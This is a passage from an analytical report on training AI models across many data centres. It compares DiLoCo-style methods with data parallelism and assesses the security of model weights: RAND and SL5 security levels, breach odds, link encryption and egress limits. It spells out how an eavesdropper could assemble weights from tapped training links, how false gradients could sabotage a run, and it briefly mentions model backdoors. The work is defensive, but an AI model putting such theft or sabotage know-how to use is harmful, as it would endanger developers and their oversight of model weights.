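| 2 learners | 94% | 80% | 54% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 94% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 96% | 86% |

Training with one learner is the same as ordinary data parallelism. The researchers' rule of thumb is that M learners reach the same goodput as a single learner with M times fewer chips. For example, 16 learners with 2.4 million chips in total reach 86 per cent goodput, close to the 88 per cent that one learner reaches with 150,000 chips.

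Google's announcement instead compares 88 per cent for eight learners with 27 per cent for the simplest form of data parallelism, both with 1.2 million chips. Data parallelism that drops failed chips and carries on, as Google's own software can do, reaches 58 per cent.

The simulation assumes a high failure rate. At the rate of interruptions on Meta's Prometheus, each chip would fail about once every five years, and the 3.7 million chips in Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design would together fail about as often as 690,000 simulated chips. The table's 600,000-chip column is therefore the better guide to such a run, with roughly 69 per cent for one learner and 96 per cent for sixteen. But the simulation also assumes that a cluster can reorganise itself within tens of seconds of a failure. In Meta's test on 98,000 chips, a failure stopped training for about 3 minutes, so real data parallelism could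 do worse than the table suggests.

Meta's method and Google's Decoupled DiLoCo both let the healthy copies keep training after a failure. Meta's copies still exchange gradients at every step, however, so each failure briefly interrupts all of them, whereas in Decoupled DiLoCo only the affected learner stops. In simulations with four or more learners, some part of the Decoupled DiLoCo system was training at least 99 per cent of the time at every system size.

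Independent learners also make it easier to use spare chips at other sites. In one experiment, four learners trained throughout and up to twelve more joined for part of the run. Every run used the same total computing, and the extra chips together did half of it. With four extra learners, Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 75 per cent of the original time. Data parallelism saved no time, because it had to pause to copy the model to the new chips and then exchange gradients over slow links. With twelve extra learners, Decoupled DiLoCo took 62 per cent of the original time and data parallelism took 80 per cent.

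### What it costs in model quality

The Google team trained models of three sizes with data parallelism and with eight decoupled learners, on the same amount of text, and tested them on questions about text and images.

| Model | Training tokens | Text: ordinary / decoupled | Images: ordinary / decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | 26 billion | 55.1 / 54.4 | 38.2 / 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 / 62.8 | 49.3 / 47.2 |
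| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 / 68.0 | 56.2 / 55.3 |

Douillard, Rush and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform equally well. Simulated failures also did little harm. A 5-billion-weight model trained on a trillion tokens with eight learners and 1.2 million simulated chips scored 69.8 on text, compared with 69.7 for data parallelism under the same failures.

Epoch AI is less optimistic. It interprets the scaling laws that Charles and colleagues fitted for DiLoCo in 2025 as showing that going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as cutting computing by a factor of 1.5. Extending the trend, Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 participants would need six times as much computing as a central run. The same trend gives a factor of about 1.8 for 23 sites.

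A loss of the size that Epoch AI describes would be hard to see in the benchmark scores. When the 2-billion-weight model trained on ten times as much text, its text score rose by 6.7 points and its image score by 9.6. If scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of text, training on 1.5 times less would lower the text score by about 1.2 points and the image score by about 1.7. The decoupled models' text scores differ from the ordinary models' by less than a point in either direction. Their image scores are lower in all three comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.1 points, but scores for data parallelism alone moved by nearly a point between runs with different failure rates. The results are consistent with no loss, or with one somewhat smaller than Epoch AI describes.

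Some evidence suggests that the loss in quality shrinks as runs grow. On 1.3 trillion tokens, the small decoupled model scored slightly higher than the ordinary one on both text and images. Charles and colleagues also found that DiLoCo improves as models, batches and training text grow. However, on 26 billion tokens without failures, the image score was 36.8 with two learners and 37.6 with eight, but fell to 33.6 with sixteen. The researchers expect larger models and more text to reduce that gap.

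Independent results are mixed. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, tried the method on nanochat, a small open-source project for training chatbots. According to the Google team, the nanochat version of DiLoCo was worse than data parallelism from pre-training onwards. Google's own 5-billion-weight decoupled model kept up with the ordinary one after further training, scoring higher on mathematics problems (35.4 against 23.8) but lower on a test of general knowledge (18.6 against 21.4).

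*Agora* describes a training run on 330 volunteer machines. They split a model with 8.6 billion weights into pipeline stages and occasionally averaged a small part of each stage's weights. The result came close to that of a centralised reference run on the same 500 billion tokens, but the machines processed only 63 per cent as much text per unit of computing power as a central cluster would. In smaller tests, training suffered only when fewer than about 85 per cent of the machines took part in the averaging.

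All of this evidence comes from small runs. Training a 5-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²² operations, around 17,000 times fewer than Grok 4 used. The Google team also used only about a thousand real chips and simulated the rest. Related methods have been used to train larger models. For example, the company Covenant AI trained a 72-billion-weight model over the internet with a version that sends only part of the changes. But no published comparison shows whether DiLoCo matches ordinary training at frontier scale.

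### When the trade is worth making

For a company that can lay fibre, the bandwidth saving alone does not justify much loss of quality. The network in Epoch AI's 23-site design costs roughly $4 billion including transceivers, or a little over $2 million a day over five years, while the server racks cost $80 million a day. Even if DiLoCo made the network free, it would save money only if it wasted less than about 3 per cent of the computing.

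Accounting for failures could change the answer. According to Google's simulation, a run the size of Epoch AI's would get about 1.4 times as much useful work from its chips with eight or sixteen learners as with one. A loss of quality equivalent to cutting computing by a factor of 1.5 would cancel that gain, but a loss of a few per cent would leave most of it. Meta's test showed that data parallelism can also recover part of the gain without changing the mathematics, which leaves less for DiLoCo to add.

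The method is more attractive when a fast link does not exist yet. A developer could add a distant campus to a training run over its existing connection of a few gigabits per second, instead of waiting for new fibre. The learners send weights instead of gradients, so a complete copy of the model crosses the link every 24 steps, which makes encrypting the link more important.

### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

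Much of the computing behind a modern model goes into work that needs even less communication between sites. In reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes many attempts at a problem, called rollouts or reasoning traces, and a program scores them. Training then makes the better attempts more likely. Chips at different sites can generate rollouts independently because no attempt depends on another, though each site needs to receive the current weights and send back text.

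Sending text takes far less data than pre-training across sites. If two sites split the layers of a model as wide as the largest Llama 3, the link carries 32 kilobytes per token in each direction. Once the model has written a token, its identifier fits in 4 bytes, so a site could send back a rollout of 10,000 tokens in 40 kilobytes, plus a little more for scores and probabilities.

The weights are larger, but they can arrive late. Epoch AI describes asynchronous reinforcement learning, in which chips generate rollouts with a version of the model that is often 2 to 5 updates old. If updates come once a minute, the weights have 2 to 5 minutes to reach a distant site. Sending a 32-billion-weight model at 16 bits per weight takes about 100 seconds at 5 Gbps. If a site drops out, the run loses only the rollouts that site was generating. In pre-training, by contrast, each step needs gradients computed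 from nearly current weights, and DiLoCo works around that requirement at some risk to quality.

The largest run of this kind over the internet that Epoch AI found is Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2. More than 800 machines wrote rollouts to improve QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion weights. Writing text takes more chip time than learning from it, because writing speed depends on how fast chips can read their memory. INTELLECT-2 also discarded groups of rollouts from which the model could learn nothing, which further raised the share of computing power used for writing them. The machines writing rollouts used about four times as much computing power as the machines that updated the weights.

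Asynchronous training across distant sites also requires extra computing. The chips that update the weights must first run each rollout through the current model again, because an older version generated it. A synchronous system would avoid this step. Epoch AI notes that Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting, although it used the same asynchronous approach.

Generating synthetic data (text that a model writes for training later models) is even less sensitive to the distance between sites. The model writing the text does not change during the work, so each site needs to receive its weights only once. Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 project also used pipeline parallelism, so no single participant had to hold the whole model.

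A developer can therefore keep the machines that update the weights on one campus and put the rest wherever power is available. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, a one-gigawatt reinforcement-learning stage would need about 200 megawatts at the central campus, and the other 800 could be spread across distant sites with ordinary connections.

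## What more sites mean for the theft and sabotage of models

Data parallelism puts a complete copy of the model at every training site. How much this helps attackers depends on their goal and on how many of the possible routes of attack go through a particular building.

### What attackers want

The weights are the most obvious target. They are the product of the computing, data and research behind a model, and a thief needs little more than chips to use them, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by the American research organisation RAND (2024). Thieves can also remove a model's safety training, as Lisa Thiergart (2025) pointed out in the talk *Security*. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, an industry group that works to protect AI developers from hostile states.

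Weights are hard to steal unnoticed because they take up so much space. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, notes that nobody can memorise them or pass them on by word of mouth. The model in Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design would take up 144 terabytes at two bytes per weight. But RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will round the weights to 4 bits, because models still work reasonably well after that. The weights would then take up 36 terabytes, which would fit on a few hard drives or take eight hours to send over a 10-gigabit internet line.

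Training methods are much smaller than model weights. According to Thiergart, a valuable method may be only a couple of lines of code, and it can speed up a rival's research and help an attacker plan sabotage. A later RAND study finds that the main ways to steal such knowledge involve people, so a central defence is to tell each employee only what the job requires. Additional data centres probably matter less for the theft of methods than for the theft of weights, since researchers can work far from the machines.

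An attacker may also want to corrupt or stop a run. Thiergart expects the incentive to grow once AI systems do much of AI research, because a developer that loses days or weeks then might never catch up. Even a rival with equally good models would gain from sabotage at that stage. *AI Integrity* (2026) covers subtler damage, such as backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and secret loyalties to a person or group.

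With data parallelism, false gradients from one site corrupt every copy of the model, because all copies apply the same combined total. In a run with 23 sites, an average site supplies about 4 per cent of that total, but an attacker could increase a site's share by enlarging its gradients unless the other sites check for this.

### What an additional site adds

RAND lists 38 ways to reach a model's weights. By a rough count, ten of them mostly require the attacker to get near a machine or cable, for example to break in, tap a line or pick up signals from electronic equipment. Each new site gives attackers another place to try these. Another 17 or so attack software, passwords or the model itself, usually from a distance. The remaining 11 exploit staff, suppliers, badly configured systems and spare copies of the weights, and new sites make some of these easier.

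Total perimeter grows more slowly than the number of sites. The fences around 23 equal square sites are together 4.8 times as long as the fence around one square site with the same total area. But each site needs its own entrances, alarms and control room.

Each site also needs its own repair staff. At the rate of interruptions on Meta's Prometheus, an average site in Epoch AI's design would be interrupted every 18 minutes. Some interruptions would need a technician, so technicians would have to be on hand day and night, along with contractors for power and cooling. RAND expects developers to monitor the whole supply chain from SL3 upwards, including the air conditioners. In Epoch AI's design, each site depends on a different gas plant, and someone who sabotaged the plant could stop the site without entering it.

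The most important thing a new site adds is another copy of the weights. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems, because a thief needs only one copy and can target the least protected. At SL3, the middle of its five security levels, several people, including a senior executive, must approve setting up a copy at a new data centre, and at most 20 people may make copies.

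More copies also weaken a defence that relies on the size of the weights. For SL4, RAND suggests that hardware limit the data leaving each protected system each year to, for example, 5 per cent of the size of the weights. A thief who rounds the weights to 4 bits has to copy only a quarter of their original size, which would take five years at one site. If the thief has access to 23 sites and each has its own allowance, it would take 11 weeks. To prevent this, the developer would have to divide a single allowance among all the sites and make an exception for the training traffic.

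Splitting the layers between two sites instead would leave only half of the model at each. A thief would have to break into both to get the whole model, although RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. But the loss of either site would stop the run.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each level by the attackers that a system should be able to stop. The table lists some of the measures RAND expects at each level. Each level also includes all the measures of the levels below it.

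| Level | Attackers | Buildings | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | An ordinary cloud provider's data centre | Basic security training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Guards; logged visitors | Regular training and simulated phishing |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, disgruntled employees | Two locked doors or checkpoints on every route; frequent searches for intruders | Background checks; screening every six months for those with access |
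| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Guards and electronic systems on every route; no phones or laptops near the machines | No one person or pair can get in without further approval |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Several armed guards at all times; frequent inspection of every device | Nobody works with the system alone |

The number of independent layers of defence also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail.

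RAND stated in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the second group is right, additional sites make little difference against the strongest states, because those states could already breach a single site.

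### What the SL5 Task Force has published

The SL5 Task Force started work in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says the project aims to give American developers the option of SL5, which they could then activate within three to six months. In November 2025 the group published its first recommendations and a scheme that sorts employees into five levels by how sensitive their access is.

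*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard from March 2026 by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. That budget is small compared with the value of the model under attack. In Epoch AI's design, the racks alone would cost about $8 billion for a 100-day run.

The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, above all buildings. Any machine with network access to protected models must stand in a "Red Zone", built to the rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms holding secret material:

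- The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with shielding against radio signals and normally no windows.
- Every entrance has two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind an authorised person.
- Only people in the highest of the five staff levels may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies cannot add such features at short notice. This is a particular problem for a developer that wants to link existing data centres, because it would have to bring each one up to the standard or leave it out. The draft would also require each copy of the weights to be isolated inside one facility, and its writers acknowledge that this may make training across distant sites infeasible.

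The standard is voluntary and still at version 0.1, although its acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief for their contributions. Government standards are also at an early stage. Thiergart presented the SL5 work, and RAND a standard for SL3, at a July 2026 workshop held by NIST (2026), the American standards agency. NIST published its own draft on data-centre security in August. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, the draft analyses threats and proposes basic measures.

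### How the chance of a breach grows

Suppose that each site has a 2 per cent chance of losing the weights to a thief during a run. This figure is only an illustration. If breaches at different sites are independent, the chance that at least one of n sites loses them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance at each site. With p = 0.02 and 23 sites this gives 37 per cent. To bring the total back to 2 per cent, the developer would have to cut the chance at each site to about 0.09 per cent.

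But breaches are not independent, because the same training software runs at every site and one flaw in it may let an attacker into all of them. According to RAND, well-funded attackers look for flaws in widely used programs because they can use them against many targets. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which exploited such a flaw, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Stolen credentials that work at every site can also expose all of them, as can a dishonest engineer who manages the whole system remotely.

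The formula can allow for this by dividing the risk in two. Let c be the chance of a breach that reaches every site, and s the chance of a breach that is specific to one site:

1 − (1 − c) × (1 − s)ⁿ

The table keeps the total risk for a single site at 2 per cent and changes only how much of it is shared.

| Share of the risk common to all sites | 1 site | 2 sites | 23 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | 37% |
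| Half | 2% | 3% | 21% |
| Nine tenths | 2% | 2.2% | 6% |
| All | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Going from one site to two adds at most two percentage points to the risk, while 23 sites could add almost nothing or multiply it 18-fold, depending on how much of the risk the sites share. The shared part is probably largest for criminals, who mostly attack remotely. RAND's experts described physical intrusion, eavesdropping and recruiting insiders as tools of a smaller group of attackers. The number of sites therefore matters more for attacks by states, which SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

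A state with a fixed budget might have to spread its effort over more sites, which would lower the chance of theft or sabotage at each one. However, RAND points out that states reuse tools they have already paid for, so attacking one more site costs them little. They can also concentrate on the weakest site.

Shared weaknesses have the opposite effect on attempts to stop a run. If attacks on different sites succeed independently, all 23 are very unlikely to go down together, but a flaw common to all of them could stop the whole run. Using different equipment at different sites would prevent this but give thieves a wider choice of flaws to exploit. Thiergart and colleagues take a middle course for the links between facilities, requiring each link to have two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

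### Why security may not limit the number of sites

Companies that serve a model from several data centres already keep a copy of its weights in each one, and RAND expects public use of a model to require many protected copies. If a company accepts that for a finished model, a few more copies during training may not change its overall risk much. A copy stolen in the first weeks of training is also less valuable, because it is far less capable than the final model.

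The developer can reduce the number of copies that are easy to steal by saving the weights to disk at only some sites, though every site needs them in its chips' memory. With Meta's method of reloading a failed group of chips from a healthy one, the developer could keep saved copies at only two or three sites.

Splitting a run across several sites also makes it harder to stop. If a run used only one site, an attack that destroyed the site could end the run. In Epoch AI's design, the largest site has about 8 per cent of the total power. If an attacker destroyed it on the first day, the others could still finish the 100-day run in about 108 days, provided the software could continue without it.

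Responding to a suspected intrusion is also cheaper with more sites. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack. Stopping all the racks in Epoch AI's design costs about $80 million a day, so managers might hesitate to do it on suspicion alone. Disconnecting one average site costs about $3.5 million a day.

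### Models that companies hold back

The comparison with released models is limited because the most sensitive models are often unreleased. In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI questioned whether the companies' strongest models were safe to release. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might hold back releases even when this is costly.

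If companies keep more models internal, they can no longer assume that a model in training will soon run in many data centres anyway. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of the most advanced models to come increasingly from research inside the company, which would make those models more attractive to steal. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training a model to strengthen security, but does not connect the delay with the number of sites.

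A model kept internal may still have to run at several sites, because a company that uses its best model for large-scale research may need more chips than one campus can hold. The SL5 draft allows for separate protected copies at different facilities.

Training sites are also harder to protect than sites that only run a finished model. For the latter, RAND suggests sealed devices that take in questions and return answers but cannot output the weights. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concludes that companies could build highly protected centres of this kind with proven technology if they accept fixed software and limited connections. Training, however, requires frequent exchanges between chips, and engineers may need to change the code during a run. RAND left open whether and how its sealed devices should let chips synchronise weights during training, and how to stop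 a thief from reconstructing the weights from gradients.

### The cost of protecting 23 sites

Some protection costs the same however many sites there are. Shielding 51,000 racks, for example, takes the same number of enclosures on one campus as on 23. Entrances, alarms, guards and vetted staff cost more with each added site.

There seems to be no published estimate of these costs for an AI data centre, so these figures are assumptions. If each site has 20 guard posts, and staffing one around the clock takes about five people, it needs 100 guards. Another 50 people handle escorts, inspections and monitoring. At an average cost of $200,000 per person per year, staffing comes to $30 million a year, or $150 million over the five-year life of the racks. With another $100 million for secure entrances, alarms and control rooms, security costs $250 million per site.

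The table shows the extra cost of protecting 23 sites instead of one, with a lower and a higher assumption. The shares are relative to Epoch AI's figures of $90 billion for construction and $240 billion for construction plus racks.

| Assumed cost per site | Extra cost for 22 more sites | Share of construction | Share of construction and racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $2.2 billion | 2% | 1% |
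| $250 million | $5.5 billion | 6% | 2% |
| $1 billion | $22 billion | 24% | 9% |

In the middle case, protecting the additional sites costs more than the roughly $4 billion for the fibre network between them, including transceivers. The protection estimate is probably somewhat too high, because one ten-gigawatt campus would need more guards than one small site. If guarding costs rise with the length of the fence, guarding the large campus would cost nearly as much as guarding five small sites, and the extra cost of protecting several sites would fall to about $4.5 billion.

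Finding suitable people may be harder than finding the money. Keeping two authorised people present at all times takes at least nine people per site, or about 200 across 23 sites, before allowing for holidays and illness. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can be secure only if no more than a few dozen people have access, though others disagreed. Guards and technicians do not need permission to read the weights, but they work close to the machines that hold them.

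Vetting and monitoring these people also takes time. Thiergart considers the American government's clearance process too slow for AI companies, and expects few leading engineers to agree to move to remote data centres. The SL5 draft lists as an open question whether companies can monitor staff closely enough in states with strict privacy laws, such as Illinois, where six of the 23 power plants in Epoch AI's design are located.

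## Encrypting and isolating the links between sites

Guards and locked doors protect the sites but not the cables between them. The cable ring in Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design is 4,800 kilometres long. Long routes usually need an amplifier every 80 kilometres or so, which would put about 60 small equipment huts along the ring. No developer could watch the whole route, so the traffic has to be useless to anyone who taps the line.

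In October 2013 the Washington Post reported, from documents leaked by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden, that America's National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart GCHQ were copying data from the fibre links between Google's data centres, and between Yahoo's. Google encrypted traffic between its users and its front-end servers, but not between its data centres. The agencies tapped the lines outside the United States with the help of a telecommunications company, and collected more than 181 million records in 30 days. Google had already started to encrypt these links and sped up the work. By March 2014 it said it encrypted every Gmail message moving between its data centres.

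### What a tapped line would reveal

An intercepted email is readable at once. The value of intercepted training traffic depends on how the developer divides the work.

Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), Meta's form of data parallelism, exchanges weights as well as gradients because each chip stores only part of the weights. Li and colleagues report that both exchanges cross between buildings in Meta's largest runs. Anyone who recorded one complete training step on such a link would have all the weights, which would be most valuable on the last day of training.

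A thief would have to tap every fibre to record a complete step, but could collect nearly all the weights over many steps by tapping one pair. Suppose a run sends its weights over 120 fibre pairs and the network spreads the packets evenly at random. A tap on one pair catches a different random sample of less than 1 per cent of the weights in each step. After 500 steps, or 40 minutes at the pace of Epoch AI's design, it has caught more than 98 per cent of the weights at least once. Late in training, the weights change so little in 40 minutes that a copy assembled from these samples would probably work almost as well as one taken from a single step. If the network instead keeps each connection on a fixed path, the tap catches the same part of the weights every time.

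Li and colleagues also describe a hybrid version (HSDP), in which the chips in each building together hold a complete set of weights and only gradients cross to other buildings. They considered it as a way to save bandwidth, but it also keeps the weights off the links between buildings. Epoch AI's design and NVIDIA's two-site run likewise send only gradients between sites.

Gradients record how the model changes. A thief who had the weights from one moment, every later gradient total and the optimiser's settings could apply the same updates and reach nearly the same final weights. Small gaps in the recording would have a limited effect on the result, because the thief copies the gradients instead of recomputing them, so an error in one update does not affect later gradients. A copy of the weights stolen in the first weeks of training is of little use by itself, but it is more useful to someone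 who can also intercept the traffic between sites.

One tap would be enough in a ring. In the earlier example with four sites, each link carries the numbers needed to work out the total for three of the four parts of the gradients. With 23 sites, any one link would carry enough for 22 of the 23 parts. But the thief would have to capture all 7,500 or so channels on that link at every step, which is far harder than stealing weights from an FSDP link and would take about as much receiving equipment as the site itself uses for the link.

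Pipeline parallelism sends activations, which contain no weights but show what one half of the model produces for each token. A thief could use them to train an imitation, though this would take considerable computing power. Activations also reveal more about the training text than gradients do, because each set belongs to a single token, while gradients average over the whole batch. The Amazon Web Services guide *Protect Communications Between ML Compute Instances in a Distributed Training Job* says that distributed training usually transmits information about the model, such as weights, and not the training data. Splitting a pipeline between sites is a partial exception, because the activations carry information about the training text.

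Training methods that synchronise only occasionally let an eavesdropper copy the model with the least effort, because they send little data between sites. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, each site sends fragments of its weights to the synchroniser and receives the updated fragments back. With 24 fragments and steps of 5 seconds, someone listening on one site's line has a full copy after two minutes. The 12-billion-weight model that Google trained across four regions takes up 24 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

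| Method between sites | What crosses the link | What a listener needs for a full copy |
|---|---|---|
| FSDP | Weights and gradients at every step | One step |
| HSDP, or a full copy at each site | Gradients at every step | An earlier copy and all later steps |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations and their gradients | Not available from the traffic alone |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | Fragments of the weights | About 24 steps |
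| Reinforcement learning with distant rollouts | Weights one way, text the other | One update |

### Encrypting a whole line

MACsec, a standard for Ethernet networks, is the usual way to encrypt a line between two pieces of network equipment. A switch or router encrypts each packet as it leaves one site, and its counterpart decrypts the packet on arrival. The chips and the training software do not have to change. MACsec adds two items to each packet:

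- A tag of 8 or 16 bytes contains a packet number. The receiver uses it to reject old packets that an attacker has recorded and sent again.
- A check value of 16 bytes depends on both the contents and the secret key. If anyone alters the packet on the way, the check fails and the receiver discards it.

Without the check value, an attacker on the line could sabotage training by adding false gradients to the total that every site applies. The check value does not help if the attacker controls a machine inside one of the sites, because the equipment there encrypts whatever that machine sends.

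Together the two items take up at most 32 bytes, which is 0.8 per cent of the data in a packet carrying 4,096 bytes. In Epoch AI's design, where the gradients take about 190 milliseconds to send, encryption would add 1.5 milliseconds, or 0.03 per cent of a 4.8-second step. The overhead rises to about 3 per cent if each packet carries 1,024 bytes.

MACsec must never use the same packet number twice with the same key, because repetition badly weakens the encryption. The original version has a 32-bit counter, which a full 800-gigabit channel would exhaust in about three minutes, so the equipment would need a new key that often on every channel. A later version with 64-bit numbers removes this problem.

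Optical-layer encryption works one level lower, on the continuous stream of bits that the equipment turns into light. The frames of that stream usually have room for a check value, so the line loses no bandwidth. The method also hides more than MACsec, which leaves the Ethernet addresses and the size and timing of each burst of traffic visible. From the size and timing, a listener could work out how long a training step takes and how much data the sites exchange, and therefore roughly how many weights the model has. An optical line sends a constant stream whether or not the sites are exchanging data, so encrypting the stream hides these patterns.

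On a long route, MACsec normally decrypts and re-encrypts the data at every Ethernet switch, so each switch needs a protected room. Optical amplifiers boost the light without decrypting the data, so a developer can leave the huts along the cable unprotected if the optical path runs unbroken between sites.

Encryption adds very little delay. The draft SL5 standard uses paired encryption devices, so each link has four, two at each end. If each device held the data for 5 microseconds, as long as the signal takes to cover one kilometre of fibre, the four would delay each round of the exchange by 20 microseconds. The delay over all 22 rounds would be less than half a millisecond, or 0.01 per cent of the step.

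The number of devices is a bigger burden. Each 800-gigabit channel needs encryption at both ends, so Epoch AI's 23 links would need about 345,000 encrypting ports. Many switches and optical modules already include encryption, so the first layer may cost little extra. If the second layer cost $5,000 per port, it would add $1.7 billion, less than 1 per cent of the $240 billion for buildings and racks. The developer would also have to manage keys for 172,500 channels, and a failed key renewal would take a channel out of service during a run.

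### Encrypting between machines

Line encryption ends at the edge of the site. Inside the building, the traffic is unencrypted, as Google's was behind its front-end servers in 2013. Anyone who gains access to the switches can read it, so the encryption equipment has to be inside the most protected area.

A developer could instead encrypt the data at each machine. AWS offers this option for training jobs and warns that it can make training take longer and cost more. The effect depends on how much the machines communicate. Simpler kinds of machine learning, such as linear models, typically take no longer, while deep learning across many machines is the most likely to slow down. AWS gives no figure for the slowdown.

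Encryption between machines adds more overhead than line encryption mainly because it covers far more traffic. Only about a ninth of the traffic in Meta's largest runs goes between buildings, so encrypting all traffic would mean processing about nine times as much data. Much of the traffic within buildings comes from tensor parallelism, where the chips cannot compute while they wait. Line encryption adds its small delay only to exchanges that already take milliseconds and often overlap with computing.

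Protection for the connections between chips in a cluster is less mature. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes how to run a model inside "trusted execution environments", where hardware keeps the weights unreadable to the rest of the machine, including its operating system, and proves which code is running. NVIDIA's H100 chips can receive encrypted weights and decrypt them only in their own memory. But the paper doesn't cover training or the connections between chips. NVIDIA advertises encrypted chip-to-chip connections for its newer Blackwell generation.

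Even with encryption, the chips at every site need protection, because they have to hold the weights unencrypted while they work. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that these methods are not mature enough for the scale and speed that AI models need.

### Traffic recorded now and read later

An attacker who cannot read encrypted traffic can store it and wait for a way to break the encryption. The storage needed depends on the training method. The weights of Epoch AI's model take up 144 terabytes. The gradients take up the same amount at each of 1.8 million steps, which adds up to about 260 exabytes over the whole run. At an assumed $15 per terabyte, storing all the gradients would cost $3.9 billion, nearly four times the budget of the strongest attacker in the SL5 draft. Recording encrypted traffic is therefore mainly a danger to runs that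 send weights.

Encrypted lines usually rely on two kinds of cryptography. A symmetric cipher, nearly always AES, scrambles the data with a key that both ends share. Public-key cryptography lets the two ends agree on that key over an open line and lets equipment check digital signatures. A large quantum computer could break the common public-key methods, though not AES with 256-bit keys, so NIST has published "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics.

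On 2 December 2026 the American government urged organisations to adopt the new post-quantum standards as soon as possible. Eight companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, backed the call in the *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026). The NSA described recent discoveries by AI companies as a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

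Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that each company's researchers had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies are moving their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and their critical systems sooner.

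The companies did not name the affected algorithms. Their remedy is to move to the post-quantum standards, which replace public-key methods, so the weak point is more likely to be in key agreement or signatures than in AES. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so anyone who works them out could use them against traffic recorded earlier. New algorithms protect only what a company sends after the switch. A 100-day training run that began on the day of the statement would end in mid-March 2027, possibly before its links had switched.

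AI has also advanced attacks on AES itself, though not enough to threaten a working link. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used the company's Mythos Preview model to find a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher, and another that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The HAWK attack does not affect systems in use either, but it is a reason not to rely on any one new scheme. A developer can derive each key from an old method and a new one together, so that an attacker has to break both.

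A company that owns both ends of its lines can more simply use MACsec with 256-bit keys that staff install by hand. The equipment derives its working keys from these using only AES, so there is no public-key exchange for an attacker to record. Carrying keys to 23 sites is much less work than guarding them. The network equipment still needs new signatures, because an attacker who could forge a signature might install altered software on the encrypting devices.

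The delay in decrypting recorded traffic also limits the damage. If breaking the encryption takes five years, the thief gets a five-year-old model, which has little commercial value if rivals have caught up. It could still be dangerous if it has capabilities that its developer never released.

### Limits on outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data can stop a thief who already controls a machine inside a site from sending the weights out, which encryption does not do. For Epoch AI's model, RAND's 5 per cent limit would allow 7.2 terabytes to leave each year, an average of 1.8 megabits per second.

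No training link can work under such a limit. The link sends gradients as large as the weights at every step, so at 6 petabits per second it could carry out the entire model in about 190 milliseconds. One gradient exchange would use up the year's allowance in its first 10 milliseconds. Even a method that sends only a 24th as much data per step would exceed the allowance during the second step.

The developer therefore has to treat all the sites and the encrypted lines between them as one area, and apply the limit wherever data leaves it. The equipment on a training link should accept traffic only from the other sites and have no route to any outside network. A thief then gains nothing by moving the weights from one site to another, unless data can leave the second site more easily. The SL5 draft is stricter, since it would isolate each copy of the weights inside a single facility.

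Outbound data is easier to cap at sites that only generate rollouts for reinforcement learning, because they send back only text. RAND's allowance of about 2 terabytes per 100-day period would cover some 50 million rollouts of 40 kilobytes each. But the central campus has to send these sites a full copy of the weights at every update, so its links to them still need an exemption from the cap.

### Training without the internet

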